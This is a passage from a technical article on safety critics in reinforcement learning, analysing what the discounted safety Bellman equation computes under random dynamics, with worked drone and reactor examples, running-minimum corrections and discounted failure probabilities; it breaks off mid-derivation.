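# What discounted safety critics mean when the dynamics are random

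## Safety margins, safety critics and three meanings of "safe"

A safety critic is a learned function that scores how close a system will come to failure from its present state. Engineers use safety critics in robotics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. Critics are often used in safety filters. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter as having a monitor that checks each action proposed by the ordinary controller, a fallback controller that keeps the system safe, and a rule for switching between the two controllers. A safety critic can serve as the monitor. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for a humanoid robot. The robot's headlight turned red when the critic predicted a fall or a collision.

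The best-known rule for training a safety critic comes from the study of deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. In these systems, a positive score means that some way of acting keeps the system out of failure. But robots work in wind, on loose ground and among people, where the same action can end well or badly. "This state is safe" then has at least three meanings, and a critic's score can imply one of them without implying the others.

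### States, margins and failure

A drone flies inside a warehouse whose doors are open to the wind. Its state s consists of its position, velocity and battery charge. Once a second, the controller picks an action a, consisting of a tilt and a thrust, and the drone moves to a next state s′. In still air, s and a determine s′, but in gusty wind they determine only the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

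The safety margin g(s) is a number for each state, positive when the state is acceptable and zero or negative when it is a failure. For the drone, let it be the distance in metres to the nearest surface, less one metre of required clearance, with a cap at 5. The states with g(s) ≤ 0 make up the failure set. (Conventions vary. Chen and colleagues give violations the positive sign, and Wang and colleagues count a margin of exactly zero as acceptable.)

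A state with a positive margin can still be unsafe. Suppose the drone is four metres from a wall, so that its margin is 3, and is flying at the wall at six metres per second. If it can brake at no more than four metres per second squared, it needs four and a half metres to stop. It has not failed yet, but it will, whatever the controller does. Wang and colleagues therefore call a set of acceptable states a "safe set" only if, from every state in it, some sequence of controls keeps the system inside the set.

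What matters, then, is the whole trajectory. Its smallest margin, M, is the lowest value that g takes along the way:

M = min over t of g(s_t).

The flight is free of failure exactly when M is positive. (On an endless flight the margin could approach zero without reaching it, but that case makes no difference here.) Under a fixed policy in still air, M is a single number for each starting state. In gusty wind, M is random and varies from flight to flight.

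### From value function to critic

A value function assigns to each state the result that a policy, or the best policy, will achieve from there on. In ordinary reinforcement learning the result is a sum of rewards. In safety analysis it is the smallest margin, and in a deterministic system the best achievable smallest margin obeys a simple recursion. The lowest point of the trajectory is either the present margin or the lowest point of everything that comes later, whichever is less:

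V(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions of V(s′) }.

For a system with few state variables, the established method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which computes V on a grid by solving a partial differential equation. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about six. Beyond that, researchers usually train a neural network, called a critic, to approximate V. Often the critic scores an action together with a state, and it is then usually written Q(s, a).

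Training moves the network's estimates towards a target. One could fly each episode to the end and use the smallest margin as the target, but Chen and colleagues point out that such targets vary a great deal and require complete trajectories. The usual alternative is a bootstrapped target, which combines one observed step with the critic's current estimate for the next state. If the present margin is 3 and the critic's estimate at s′ is 1, the target under the recursion above is min{3, 1} = 1, and training moves the estimate at s slightly towards 1. Errors in the estimate at s′ pass into the target, so the method depends on repeated updates to reduce them.

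### Why the equation has a discount

The plain recursion need not reduce errors in a critic's initial values. Suppose the drone can only hover forever in still air at margin 3. The recursion becomes V = min{3, V}, which every number up to 3 solves. The correct value is 3, but a critic that starts at −10 already satisfies the equation and stays there. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) show in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that the same problem affects whole value functions, since any constant below the lowest possible margin solves the undiscounted equation. Grid methods avoid this problem by starting from V = g, but a neural network that learns from scattered samples has no comparable protection.

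The remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of what happens later. The discounted safety Bellman equation, in its usual deterministic form, is

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over actions of V(s′) }.

For the hovering drone this gives V = 3(1 − γ) + γ min{3, V}, whose only solution is 3. The solution is unique in general too. If two guesses at V differ by at most ε in any state, taking a maximum over actions cannot widen that gap, nor can taking a minimum with g(s), and multiplying by γ then shrinks it to at most γε. Such an update is called a contraction, and repeating it converges to the same solution from any starting guess. At γ = 0.99, five hundred exact updates reduce an initial error to less than one per cent of its size.

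Akametalu and colleagues introduced discounting into this problem and proved the contraction for their version of the update. They tested it on a standard system, a point that accelerates along a line and must stay within a box of allowed positions and speeds. Starting from the margin function and starting from all zeros led to solutions that differed by about 0.0003. A year later, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, using the equation displayed above. They checked the results of Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, against analytic and numerical solutions, then moved on to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. The two papers differ in what they assume about disturbances. The 2018 formulation includes an opponent who chooses disturbances to cause failure,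 while Ganai and colleagues' survey lists the 2019 work under "None/Deterministic".

The two updates are close relatives. Some algebra puts both, leaving the opponent out, into the form

V(s) = min{ g(s), (1 − γ)c + γ max over actions of V(s′) }.

In the 2018 version, c is the highest margin possible in any state, and in the 2019 version it is g(s), the current state's margin. Since g(s) can't exceed that maximum, the 2019 value is never above the 2018 value. Neither is ever below the true, undiscounted value, so any error in either value is an overestimate, and the 2019 version is at least as accurate at the same γ.

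How far they err depends on how distant the failure is. Let the drone hover at margin 3 with a battery that will die in n seconds, after which it drops to the floor and stays there at margin −1. The true value is −1 for every n, since nothing can prevent the fall. The discounted equation gives 3 − 4γⁿ instead. At γ = 0.99 that number is positive as soon as the fall is 29 seconds away or more, so a monitor that watches only the sign raises no alarm until 28 seconds before a certain crash. At γ = 0.999 the warning time is about ten times as long. (The 2018 version, with its cap of 5, gives 18 seconds at γ = 0.99.)

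Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the discount γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ, it ends at once and only the present margin counts. They use this interpretation to derive a discounted equation for tasks that also have a goal to reach. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, object that Fisac and colleagues inserted the discount directly into the update without deriving it from an objective for whole trajectories. Akametalu and colleagues started from such an objective, but they concede that no single level of their discounted value marks the boundary of the safe set exactly.

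In both versions, the discounted value approaches the true value as γ approaches 1, but the contraction disappears in the same limit. Chen and colleagues describe this as a coupling of training stability and accuracy. The common compromise is to raise γ during training, from 0.9 to 0.99 in their baseline. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a critic trained this way does not qualify as a safety filter because of the discount.

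### Three readings of a safe state

The example so far assumed still air. Suppose instead that the wind is random, and that the policy and the horizon are fixed, say at a ten-minute flight. The smallest margin M can then differ between flights that start from the same state, so "this state is safe" can mean any of the following.

1. The expected smallest margin is positive: E[M] > 0. If one flew from this state a great many times and averaged the closest approaches, the average would lie on the right side of zero.
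2. The safety probability is high enough: P(M > 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of failure that the designer will accept, such as one flight in a thousand.
3. The worst-case margin is positive. For every sequence of gusts that the wind model allows, including the most harmful one, M stays above zero.

Each of these depends on a choice that the word "safe" doesn't specify. The average depends on the units and the cap of g, because a large margin on one flight can offset a crash on another. The probability does not measure how narrow an escape was or how hard a crash was, but it depends heavily on the horizon, because a policy with a small risk every minute has a large risk over a year. The worst case depends on which disturbances the model allows. If it allows gusts of any strength, no state in the warehouse counts as safe.

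In a deterministic system, all three tests of safety agree in every state. From a given state the policy produces one trajectory, with one smallest margin m, so the average of M and its worst case are both m. The safety probability is 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise, so it meets any requirement with δ below 1 exactly when m is positive. Someone who works only with deterministic systems therefore never has to say which test they mean. The discounted critic also agrees with the three tests as γ approaches 1. When outcomes are random, the tests can disagree, and it is no longer clear which of the three quantities, if any, the same update computes.

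### The readings among the constraints of safe reinforcement learning

The wider field of safe reinforcement learning usually seeks the policy with the most reward among those that satisfy a safety constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort these constraints into seven types. Three limit an expected value: the total cost over an episode, the number of visits to unsafe states (usually discounted), or the cost at each step. One limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The last three must hold with probability 1. One of these limits the total cost, and the other two limit the cost at each step, with a threshold that is fixed in one and changes over time in the other.

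The probability reading is the joint chance constraint on this list, with the failure set as the set of unsafe states and δ as the permitted risk. Wachi and colleagues call it quite challenging to solve directly, and most work replaces it with something easier. One substitute is the expected number of unsafe steps. This is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so the substitute is conservative, sometimes very conservative. If one flight in a hundred fails and each failed flight spends twenty steps in the failure set, the probability of failure is 0.01 while the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2.

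The worst-case reading is closest to the constraints that must hold with probability 1 at every step, because both depend on which next states are possible. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) counts an action as safe only if every next state it can produce, however unlikely, lies in the largest set within which the system can remain for ever. With finitely many possible gusts and a finite horizon, safety with probability 1 and a positive worst-case margin are the same condition, provided that the allowed gusts are exactly those with a positive probability of occurring. These sets often differ, since an engineer may leave out rare gusts or add some that the random model lacks. Wachi and colleagues follow an older classification that puts worst-case criteria in a family of their own, outside the seven types.

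The expected smallest margin, E[M], is missing from the list, which is odd because it seems a natural fit for a rule built on minima. The closest constraint on the list is the limit on expected cost at each step. That constraint applies to the worst average over flights at any step, whereas E[M] is the average of each flight's smallest margin. If different flights come close to the wall at different times, the average margin can be comfortable at every step even though nearly every flight has a close call. A positive E[M] guarantees a positive average margin at each step, but the converse fails.

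Several kinds of evidence bear on which reading a given critic supports. Proofs establish what an update converges to, usually under conditions that practice does not meet. Hsu and colleagues, for example, prove convergence for a finite table of states and actions, and say that the guarantee does not extend to deep networks. Exact calculations on systems with a handful of states, like the one with the dying battery, can refute a general claim, and a reader can check them by hand. Experiments include the effects of training errors. On a simulated car with deterministic motion, Hsu and colleagues' network, which scored reaching a goal as well as avoiding failure, had a false-success rate of 6.6 per cent, where a false success is a state that the network rated as a success but from which the learned policy failed. The wording of the papers also matters, because a paper may use "safe" or "guarantee"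 on the basis of a deterministic theorem and then use the same word to describe a robot that works in noise.

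## What the recursion converges to when outcomes are random

A critic trains on one sampled transition at a time. In gusty wind, the target for a given state and action therefore varies from visit to visit, even while the critic's estimates stand still. The upward and downward corrections balance when the estimate equals the average target, and a table of estimates settles there if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. For a fixed policy, the discounted safety Bellman equation therefore becomes

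V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ E[ min{ g(s), V(s′) } ],

where E is the average over next states s′.

The update is still a contraction, because averaging over next states cannot widen the gap between two estimates of V. Training therefore converges as well as it does with deterministic dynamics, and the engineer cannot tell from how it behaves that the limit may have a different meaning.

Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, study a broad family of such recursions, which apply a non-linear function to the reward and the next state's value before averaging. They point out that the equation itself then defines a state's value, which depends on how chance interacts with the non-linearity. In one of their examples, one action leads for certain to a state worth 1, and another leads with probability p to a state worth 2/p and otherwise to nothing. The gamble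 is worth 2 on average, so ordinary discounting always favours it. They replace the factor γ with a power, so that a future value v counts as (v + 1)^γ − 1. With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the certain option then scores 0.41 and the gamble 0.13. A minimum is also non-linear, and its effect depends on whether it is taken before or after the average.

### Two places for the average

Some papers write the equation with the average inside the minimum:

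V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), E[V(s′)] }.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines its safety critic this way. We call this the inner-average form, and we use "outer-average form" for the equation that results from sampled targets. In a deterministic system there is only one next state, so the two forms are the same.

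A chemical reactor shows how the two forms differ. Its margin is the number of degrees its temperature is below a limit, currently 2. On the next step, a cooling pump either keeps running, which raises the margin to 10, or trips, which lowers it to −4, with equal probability. Without discounting, the outer-average form averages the targets min{2, 10} = 2 and min{2, −4} = −4 to get −1, which marks the state as unsafe. The inner-average form first averages 10 and −4 to get 3, then takes min{2, 3} = 2, which gives the state its full current margin even though half of all runs end in failure. The expected smallest margin E[M] is −1 here, so the outer-average form is right.

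The two forms also require different training targets. A target computed from a single sampled next state averages to the outer-average form. To train the inner-average form, a program must estimate the average of V(s′) before taking the minimum, either from several simulated next states or with a second learned function. A proof about one form does not automatically apply to an algorithm that implements the other.

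### Why the critic overstates the expected smallest margin

The outer-average form was right about the reactor only because chance struck on the very next step. In general, without a discount,

E[M] ≤ outer-average value ≤ inner-average value.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which applies to functions whose graph never bends upward. For such a function, the average of its values is at most its value at the average. The function min{g, x} meets this condition because it rises with slope one until x reaches g and is flat from there on. Hence E[min{g, X}] ≤ min{g, E[X]} for any random quantity X.

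For a finite horizon, the ordering can be proved by working backwards from the last step, where all three quantities equal g. Suppose the ordering holds in every possible next state, and let M′ be the smallest margin from the next state onwards, so that M = min{g(s), M′}. Given the next state s′, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of min{g(s), M′} is at most min{g(s), E[M′]}, and by supposition E[M′] is at most the outer-average value at s′. Averaging over s′ gives the left-hand inequality at s. Applying Jensen's inequality to the outer-average value at the random next state gives the right-hand one. The argument also holds when the critic takes the maximum over actions at each step, in which case its value is at least the E[M] of every policy.

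Both forms compute a nested expectation, in which minimum and average alternate step by step. E[M] instead takes one minimum over each whole trajectory and then averages those minima once.

The gap can be wide when the reactor recovers before the random event. Suppose it starts at margin 1 and cools to margin 10, after which the pump holds (margin 10) or trips (margin −4) with equal chance. Both forms give (10 − 4)/2 = 3 in the middle state and min{1, 3} = 1 at the start, so the critic's starting value is the same as if failure were impossible. But the smallest margins in the two possible runs are 1 and −4, so E[M] = −1.5 and the safety probability is one half.

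The recursion carries a margin across only one transition. In the middle state, the critic averages an outcome of 10 with a failure at −4 and gets 3, so the good outcome offsets the failure. Measured from the start, the 10 should count as only 1, because the run's margin has already been down to 1. But the critic keeps only the average and cannot recover the two outcomes from it. If the reactor had stayed at margin 1 in the middle state, the outer-average value would have been correct, at −1.5.

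The example also does not depend on even odds. If the pump trips with probability p, the middle state is worth 10 − 14p. The start is worth 1 for every p up to 64 per cent and has a positive value up to 71 per cent, whereas E[M] = 1 − 5p is already negative above 20 per cent. Raising the discount factor does not remove the overestimate. At even odds, the middle state is worth more than 3 when γ is below 1, so the start is worth 1 at every γ. The reactor's overestimate therefore has a different cause from the dying battery's, which vanished as γ approached 1.

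When the dynamics are random, training on targets from complete episodes leads to a different value than training on bootstrapped targets. The complete-episode targets average to E[M] regardless of the noise. In a deterministic system, both methods lead to the same value as γ approaches 1, so an engineer can choose between them on practical grounds.

The method of Chen and colleagues, λ-Reachability, lies between the two. It draws a random number of steps n and takes the lowest margin observed over those steps. It then includes the critic's estimate for the state after them, with a probability that falls as n grows. A parameter λ sets the average length at 1/(1 − λ) steps. For the reactor that recovers, a draw of n = 1 reproduces the nested value of 1, and any longer draw yields −1.5 on average. If the chance of dropping the final estimate is negligible, the critic's value at the start is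 1 − 2.5λ. That is 1 at λ = 0, −0.25 at λ = 0.5, and about −1.48 at the 0.99 that Chen and colleagues used on their humanoid. They state the theory for deterministic dynamics and motivate the method by noting that early estimates are poor and one-step updates spread information slowly. A smaller nesting error would be a further advantage wherever the dynamics are random.

### The discount as a random stopping time

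Chen and colleagues, like Hsu and colleagues before them, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues at each step. If this reading also held for whole trajectories, the critic's value would be the expected smallest margin up to the random moment when the episode stops, and a discounted critic would have a clear meaning at any γ.

A path with no randomness except the stopping time is enough to test this. If the pump is certain to trip, the reactor passes through margins 1, 10 and −4 and then stays at −4. With γ = 0.9, the recursion gives −4 for the last state, 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.6 for the middle state, and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2.6) = −2.24 for the start. Under the stopping interpretation, the episode ends before the failure with probability 0.19, with a smallest margin of 1, and reaches the failure with probability 0.81, with a smallest margin of −4. The expected smallest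 margin up to the stop is 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × (−4) = −3.05.

With γ = 0.5, the two numbers differ in sign. The middle state has value 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the start has value 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × min{1, 3} = 1, while the stopped expectation is −0.25. A perfectly converged critic therefore assigns +1, the full current margin, to a state from which failure is certain in two steps.

As before, the cause is that the recursion averages at every step. The weights 1 − γ and γ act as a coin toss that decides whether to stop, and the recursion averages over that toss just as it averages over the pump. In the middle state, it averages stopping at a margin of 10 with continuing to −4, even though any run that stops there has already reached a margin of 1. The proof by Jensen's inequality therefore also applies to the coin toss, so the discounted value is never below the stopped expectation, which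 is never below E[M]. The random-stop interpretation does hold on paths where the margin never rises, because the current margin is then always the lowest so far. This is true of the battery example, whose value of 3 − 4γⁿ is the expected smallest margin up to a random stop.

It also holds for some quantities that are not margins. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a discounted value for reaching a base set safely, and gives it both a hitting-time and a random-horizon interpretation. The sum that defines this value has at most one nonzero term, at the first safe arrival, so there is no earlier close call for it to omit. For margins, the discount changes what the value measures even when the dynamics are deterministic, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) objects to discounted formulations that obtain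 their contraction through such a change.

### How the error came to light in work on maximum rewards

Researchers found the problem while working on a different task, maximizing the expected maximum reward. In drug design, for example, a program that assembles molecules step by step should be judged by the best molecule it finds, not by the sum of all its scores. According to *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024), Quah and Quek (2006) made the first attempt to replace the sum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a maximum. They derived a learning rule for this objective, but interchanged expectation and maximum in the derivation.

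In *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning*, Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) partly corrected the error, although Veviurko and colleagues credit them with correcting it. Their derivation starts from the right quantity, the expected maximum of all discounted rewards. Its second line then moves the average over everything beyond the next step inside the maximum with the current reward. By Jensen's inequality, that step is an equality only in special cases. The recursion they derive has the average outside the maximum, but the operators for which they prove convergence have it inside. The update rule they run uses single samples, so it follows the form with the average outside.

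The toy experiment could not have revealed any of this, because its moves were deterministic. An agent walked through a grid of gold mines for eleven steps. As intended, ordinary Q-learning took the route with the larger total, 27.5, while the maximum-based version always went to the single richest mine, worth 9, and collected a total of 26.8.

Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, replaced the sum with a wider class of operations and gave sufficient conditions for the updates to find an optimal policy. Their experiments used the "bottleneck" objective, the smallest reward along the way, for instance in network routing, where the slowest link limits the flow. This objective is mathematically the same as the smallest margin. They concluded that the optimum is guaranteed only when the transitions are deterministic. Veviurko and colleagues then connected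 this work to safety, describing the critics of Fisac and colleagues and of Hsu and colleagues as a parallel line of work with the same limitation.

Veviurko and colleagues also give a three-state example in which the learned values lead to the wrong choice. The initial action gives a reward of 6 for certain. The next reward is either 12 or 0 under the first policy and either 9 or 7 under the second, with equal chance in each case. The expected maximum is (12 + 6)/2 = 9 for the first policy and (9 + 7)/2 = 8 for the second. The recursion instead averages the possible second rewards, which gives 6 and 8, and then takes the larger of that average and the initial 6. The learned values are therefore 6 for the first policy and 8 for the second, which reverses the correct ranking.

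For rewards, the nested value is too low, because a maximum is convex, whereas a minimum is concave. The same arithmetic becomes dangerous when the numbers are costs. Suppose the two payments are instead temperatures with a limit of 10, and the reactor cools to zero between them. The margin below the limit is then 4 at first and 10 in the middle. The bolder policy ends with a margin of −2 or 10, and the steadier one with 1 or 3. The recursion gives the bolder policy 4 and the steadier policy 2, but their true expected smallest margins are 1 and 2. A controller guided by the critic therefore picks a policy that fails half the time over one that never fails.

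### Adding the running minimum to the state

No recursion in E[M] alone can repair this, since the average over the future depends on how low the margin has already been. The remedy is to carry that information along. Let m be the running minimum, the lowest margin so far, and let U(s, m) be the expected value of the smaller of m and the smallest margin from s onwards. Then, without a discount,

U(s, m) = E[ U(s′, min{ m, g(s) }) ],

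and at the last step U(s, m) = min{m, g(s)}. The minimum now acts on two numbers that are both known before the next state is drawn at random, so there is nothing for Jensen's inequality to spoil. In the reactor that recovers, the 1 from the first state travels on through the middle state. At the end, the two branches give min{1, 10} = 1 and min{1, −4} = −4, and the average is the correct −1.5.

Veviurko and colleagues built this remedy for maximum rewards, taking the idea from stochastic optimal control. Their discount shrinks later rewards, so they divide the running maximum by γ at each step to keep it comparable, and they prove that the resulting update is a contraction. For margins one can instead keep the random stop:

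U(s, m) = (1 − γ) min{ m, g(s) } + γ E[ U(s′, min{ m, g(s) }) ].

This is also a contraction, and its solution is exactly the expected smallest margin up to the stop. On the deterministic path 1, 10, −4 with γ = 0.9, the solution is −3.05. With the extra input, the stopping interpretation of the discount is correct.

A second construction leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) also adds the running minimum m to the state, but it changes the reward as well. After the first step, the agent receives min{0, r − m}, the change in the running minimum when the new value r arrives. On the path 1, 10, −4, the rewards are 1, 0 and −5, which sum to −4, the smallest margin. The objective is again an ordinary sum, so any standard method applies, along with its convergence guarantees.

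Their two-step example shows why the best action can depend on the running minimum. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the goal is to maximize the expected minimum of the two rewards. In the second step, a cautious action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a first reward of 1, the minimum is 0 with the cautious action and 0.7 on average with the risky one. After a first reward of −1, the minimum can't rise above −1. It stays at −1 with the cautious action and averages −1.1 with the risky one. The best policy is therefore to take the risky action after 1 and the cautious action after −1, which gives an expected minimum of −0.15.

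A policy that ignores the first reward cannot achieve this. Nägele and colleagues report that the method of Cui and Yu always chooses caution and obtains −0.5. Ignoring the first reward accounts for only 0.05 of the shortfall, because always taking the risk would give −0.2. The rest probably comes from how the method values the risky action. It learns a value of −0.2 for that action, although the average reward is 0.7. This fits an update that treats the end of the episode as worth zero and so caps the reward of 1 at 0.

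The experimental evidence for the repair is encouraging, though none of it comes from a safety critic. Veviurko and colleagues used TD3, an algorithm that trains a policy together with its critics, to push a ball through a maze in which random actions sometimes replaced the chosen ones. TD3 solved the maze when the running maximum was added, but when it used the rule of Gottipati and colleagues, its results were highly inconsistent. The running maximum also gives the policy a new input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correcting the value. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft in random wind. Agents penalized for the highest speed of the flight consistently found a better trade-off between speed and the landing task than agents penalized for the squared speed at every step. This result supports optimizing the extreme value itself, but the experiment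 did not compare the repaired recursion with the nested one.

The safety critic needs one more input, m. A monitor that evaluates only future safety sets m to the cap of the margin, so that the past has no influence. Training must also cover other values of m, but this requires no extra flights, because m changes by a known rule and each recorded transition can be used with any value of m.

Whether a controller should act on m is a harder question. Under E[M], once a reactor has come within one degree of its limit, keeping it ten degrees away afterwards doesn't improve the score, because only a new low can change it. Resetting m at every step removes this indifference, but the best plan can then change from one step to the next. In the three-state example of Veviurko and colleagues, the bolder policy is better from the first state, where the 6 already obtained counts, but the steadier policy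 is better if m is reset in the second state.

### Signed margins and clipped costs

Ganai and colleagues write in their survey that the undiscounted recursion, applied in a stochastic setting, would return "the expected maximum cost along a trajectory". The recursion computes a nested expectation, which does not always equal the expected maximum. When the cost is a margin with its sign reversed, the recursion can understate the expected maximum but never overstate it. For the reactor that recovers, it gives a cost of −1, while the expected maximum is 1.5.

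The statement is much closer to true under the survey's own convention, where the cost is zero in every acceptable state and positive only in a violation. This amounts to setting all positive margins to zero, so a comfortable state can no longer offset a failure. The same reactor then has costs of 0, 0 and either 0 or 4, and both the recursion and the true expectation give 2. The remaining errors come only from combining violations of different depths. If the reactor starts one degree above its limit, cools down, and then faces the same pump, the recursion gives 2, but the correct value is 2.5.

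Clipping stops the critic from distinguishing a narrow escape from a wide one. The critic's value is zero only where the probability of failure is zero, and Ganai and colleagues observe that few states are likely to meet that condition under a stochastic policy. They therefore consider such a value of little use for hard constraints, and instead use a cost that takes only the values 0 and 1.

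## What a critic must compute to estimate the probability of staying safe

Replacing the margin with 1 for acceptable states and 0 for failures removes the error that made the recovering reactor look safe. The safety recursion then becomes a standard recursion for the probability of staying safe.

### The recursion for the safety probability

Let I(s) be 1 if the state s is acceptable and 0 if it is a failure. The product of these numbers along a trajectory is 1 if no failure occurs and 0 otherwise, so the average of the product is the safety probability. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, build their method on this observation. Write p_n(s) for the probability that the system, starting in s under a fixed policy, is acceptable now and stays so for the next n steps. With no steps left, p_0(s)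 = I(s). With n steps left, the factor I(s) doesn't depend on what happens next, so it comes outside the average. The remaining factors pose the same problem from s′ with one step fewer:

p_n(s) = I(s) E[ p_{n−1}(s′) ].

If the controller picks the action with the largest average at each step, the recursion gives the highest safety probability that any policy can achieve. Abate and colleagues call the set of states where this probability is at least 1 − ε a "maximal probabilistic safe set". This is the probability reading of "safe", and ε is the permitted risk. In their example, a controller must keep several rooms within a temperature range, but it can heat only one room at a time and random noise disturbs them all. The best room to heat can depend on both the temperatures and the number of steps left.

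To compare this with the safety recursion, we can replace g(s) with I(s), so that every value lies between 0 and 1. In an acceptable state min{1, x} = x, and in a failure min{0, x} = 0, so the minimum equals I(s) times x. Multiplying by a fixed number before averaging gives the same result as multiplying afterwards, so the outer-average and inner-average forms agree. Jensen's inequality holds with equality here because min{g, x} bends only at x = g, which is an end of the range when g is 0 or 1, so the values being averaged never lie on both sides of the bend. The expected smallest margin E[M] also agrees, since M is now 1 on a safe trajectory and 0 on a failed one.

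When the reactor recovers and its pump then holds or trips with equal probability, the middle state now gets the value 1/2 and the start gets min{1, 1/2} = 1/2, which is correct. For the same reason, *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) can put the average inside a maximum of 0/1 violation indicators without introducing an error.

A critic that estimates the probability of staying safe gets a weaker training signal. A flight that clears the wall by a centimetre produces the same targets as one that clears it by five metres, so the critic learns about danger only from failures.

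### What the discount does to the probability

The recursion of Abate and colleagues counts down to a known starting point, p_0. A critic with no counter has to solve p(s) = I(s) E[p(s′)] instead, and p = 0 everywhere solves that equation for any system. As with margins, the usual remedy is a discount. Put I(s) in place of g(s) in the discounted safety Bellman equation and let D = 1 − V. The equation then reduces to D(s) = 1 in a failure and D(s) = γ E[D(s′)] in every other state. Each step before the first failure contributes one factor of γ, so

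D(s) = E[γ^τ],

where τ is the time of the first failure, and γ^τ counts as 0 if no failure ever comes. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, prove that this discounted failure probability is the only bounded solution. They also point out that a low value can mean either that failure is unlikely or that it is far off. They use the value only to penalize risky moves in training, and control the strength of the penalty with a separate count of the costs that actually occur.

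D is the probability of a different event, namely that the trajectory fails before the episode stops at random. If the episode continues with probability γ at each step, it lasts until a failure at step τ with probability γ^τ. This interpretation did not hold for margins that dip and recover, but it holds here because a trajectory that has failed once counts as failed from then on. At γ = 0.99 the episode stops after 99 steps on average, so failures several hundred steps away hardly affect D.

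Three cases show the effect at γ = 0.99.

| From this state | Failure within 1,000 steps | Failure ever | Discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain failure at step 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Chance of 0.001 of failing at every step | 0.63 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Chance of 0.1 of failing at the next step, then safe for ever | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 |

The second state is six times as likely as the third to fail within 1,000 steps, but it has the lower score. A state that is certain to fail at step 300 scores 0.05, so a controller that picks the action with the lowest D would choose certain failure in five minutes over a 90% chance of lasting safety.

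Since γ^τ is at most 1, D can underestimate the true probability of ever failing but never overestimate it. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) makes this point about its "discounted risk", and suggests also keeping an undiscounted estimate to judge whether a state's risk is too high. Later work is less careful, though *Recovery RL* (2020) does describe its critic's output as a "discounted future probability". *Learning to be Safe* (2020) introduces its critic as an estimate of the future failure probability, then trains it with a discount that limits how far back the failure signal travels. *SCPO* (2023) argues that a discounted critic can still "be interpreted as the probability of visiting an unsafe state" because its value is at most 1, but a value can meet that condition without being the probability of that event.

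The same error is harmless for good events. Discounting underestimates the probability of reaching a goal safely, so the estimate is cautious. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires its certificates to be lower bounds of this kind.

### Margins of +1 and −1

Suppose the engineer wants to keep the familiar test of whether the value is positive, and so gives every acceptable state a margin of +1 and every failure a margin of −1. This margin is 2I(s) − 1, and the critic's value becomes

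V(s) = 1 − 2D(s).

The value is positive exactly when the discounted failure probability is below one half. At γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to fail at step 100 has a value of +0.27, and any state whose certain failure is at least 69 steps away has a positive value. Without a discount, a positive value would mean that the probability of staying safe is above one half, which is still far from what most designers intend.

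Zero is a natural threshold only in deterministic systems, where the probability of failure is either 0 or 1. A designer who accepts one failure in a thousand must either compare V with 0.998 or give failures a margin of −999, so that V = 0 corresponds to D = 0.001. Either way, the critic must be very accurate near the threshold. On the scale from −1 to +1, an error of 0.002 is as large as the permitted risk. The discount also still makes D lower than the actual probability of failure.

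### When every state carries some hazard

Dropping the discount and asking for the probability of never failing causes a different problem. Let the drone patrol a warehouse with two areas, an aisle and a doorway. In the aisle, each second, it stays with probability 0.98 and drifts to the doorway with probability 0.02. In the doorway it stays with probability 0.95, returns to the aisle with probability 0.02 and crashes with probability 0.03. The transition matrix restricted to the two safe states is

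Q = [ 0.98  0.02 ; 0.02  0.95 ],

with one row for each area. The second row sums to only 0.97 because the crash is missing from it.

The recursion for the safety probability now multiplies a list of two numbers by Q once per step, starting from (1, 1). An eigenvector is a list that Q merely rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Here (2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.99, and (1, −2) is one with eigenvalue 0.94. The starting list (1, 1) is 0.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second, so after n seconds the safety probabilities are

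aisle: 1.2 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.2 × 0.94ⁿ

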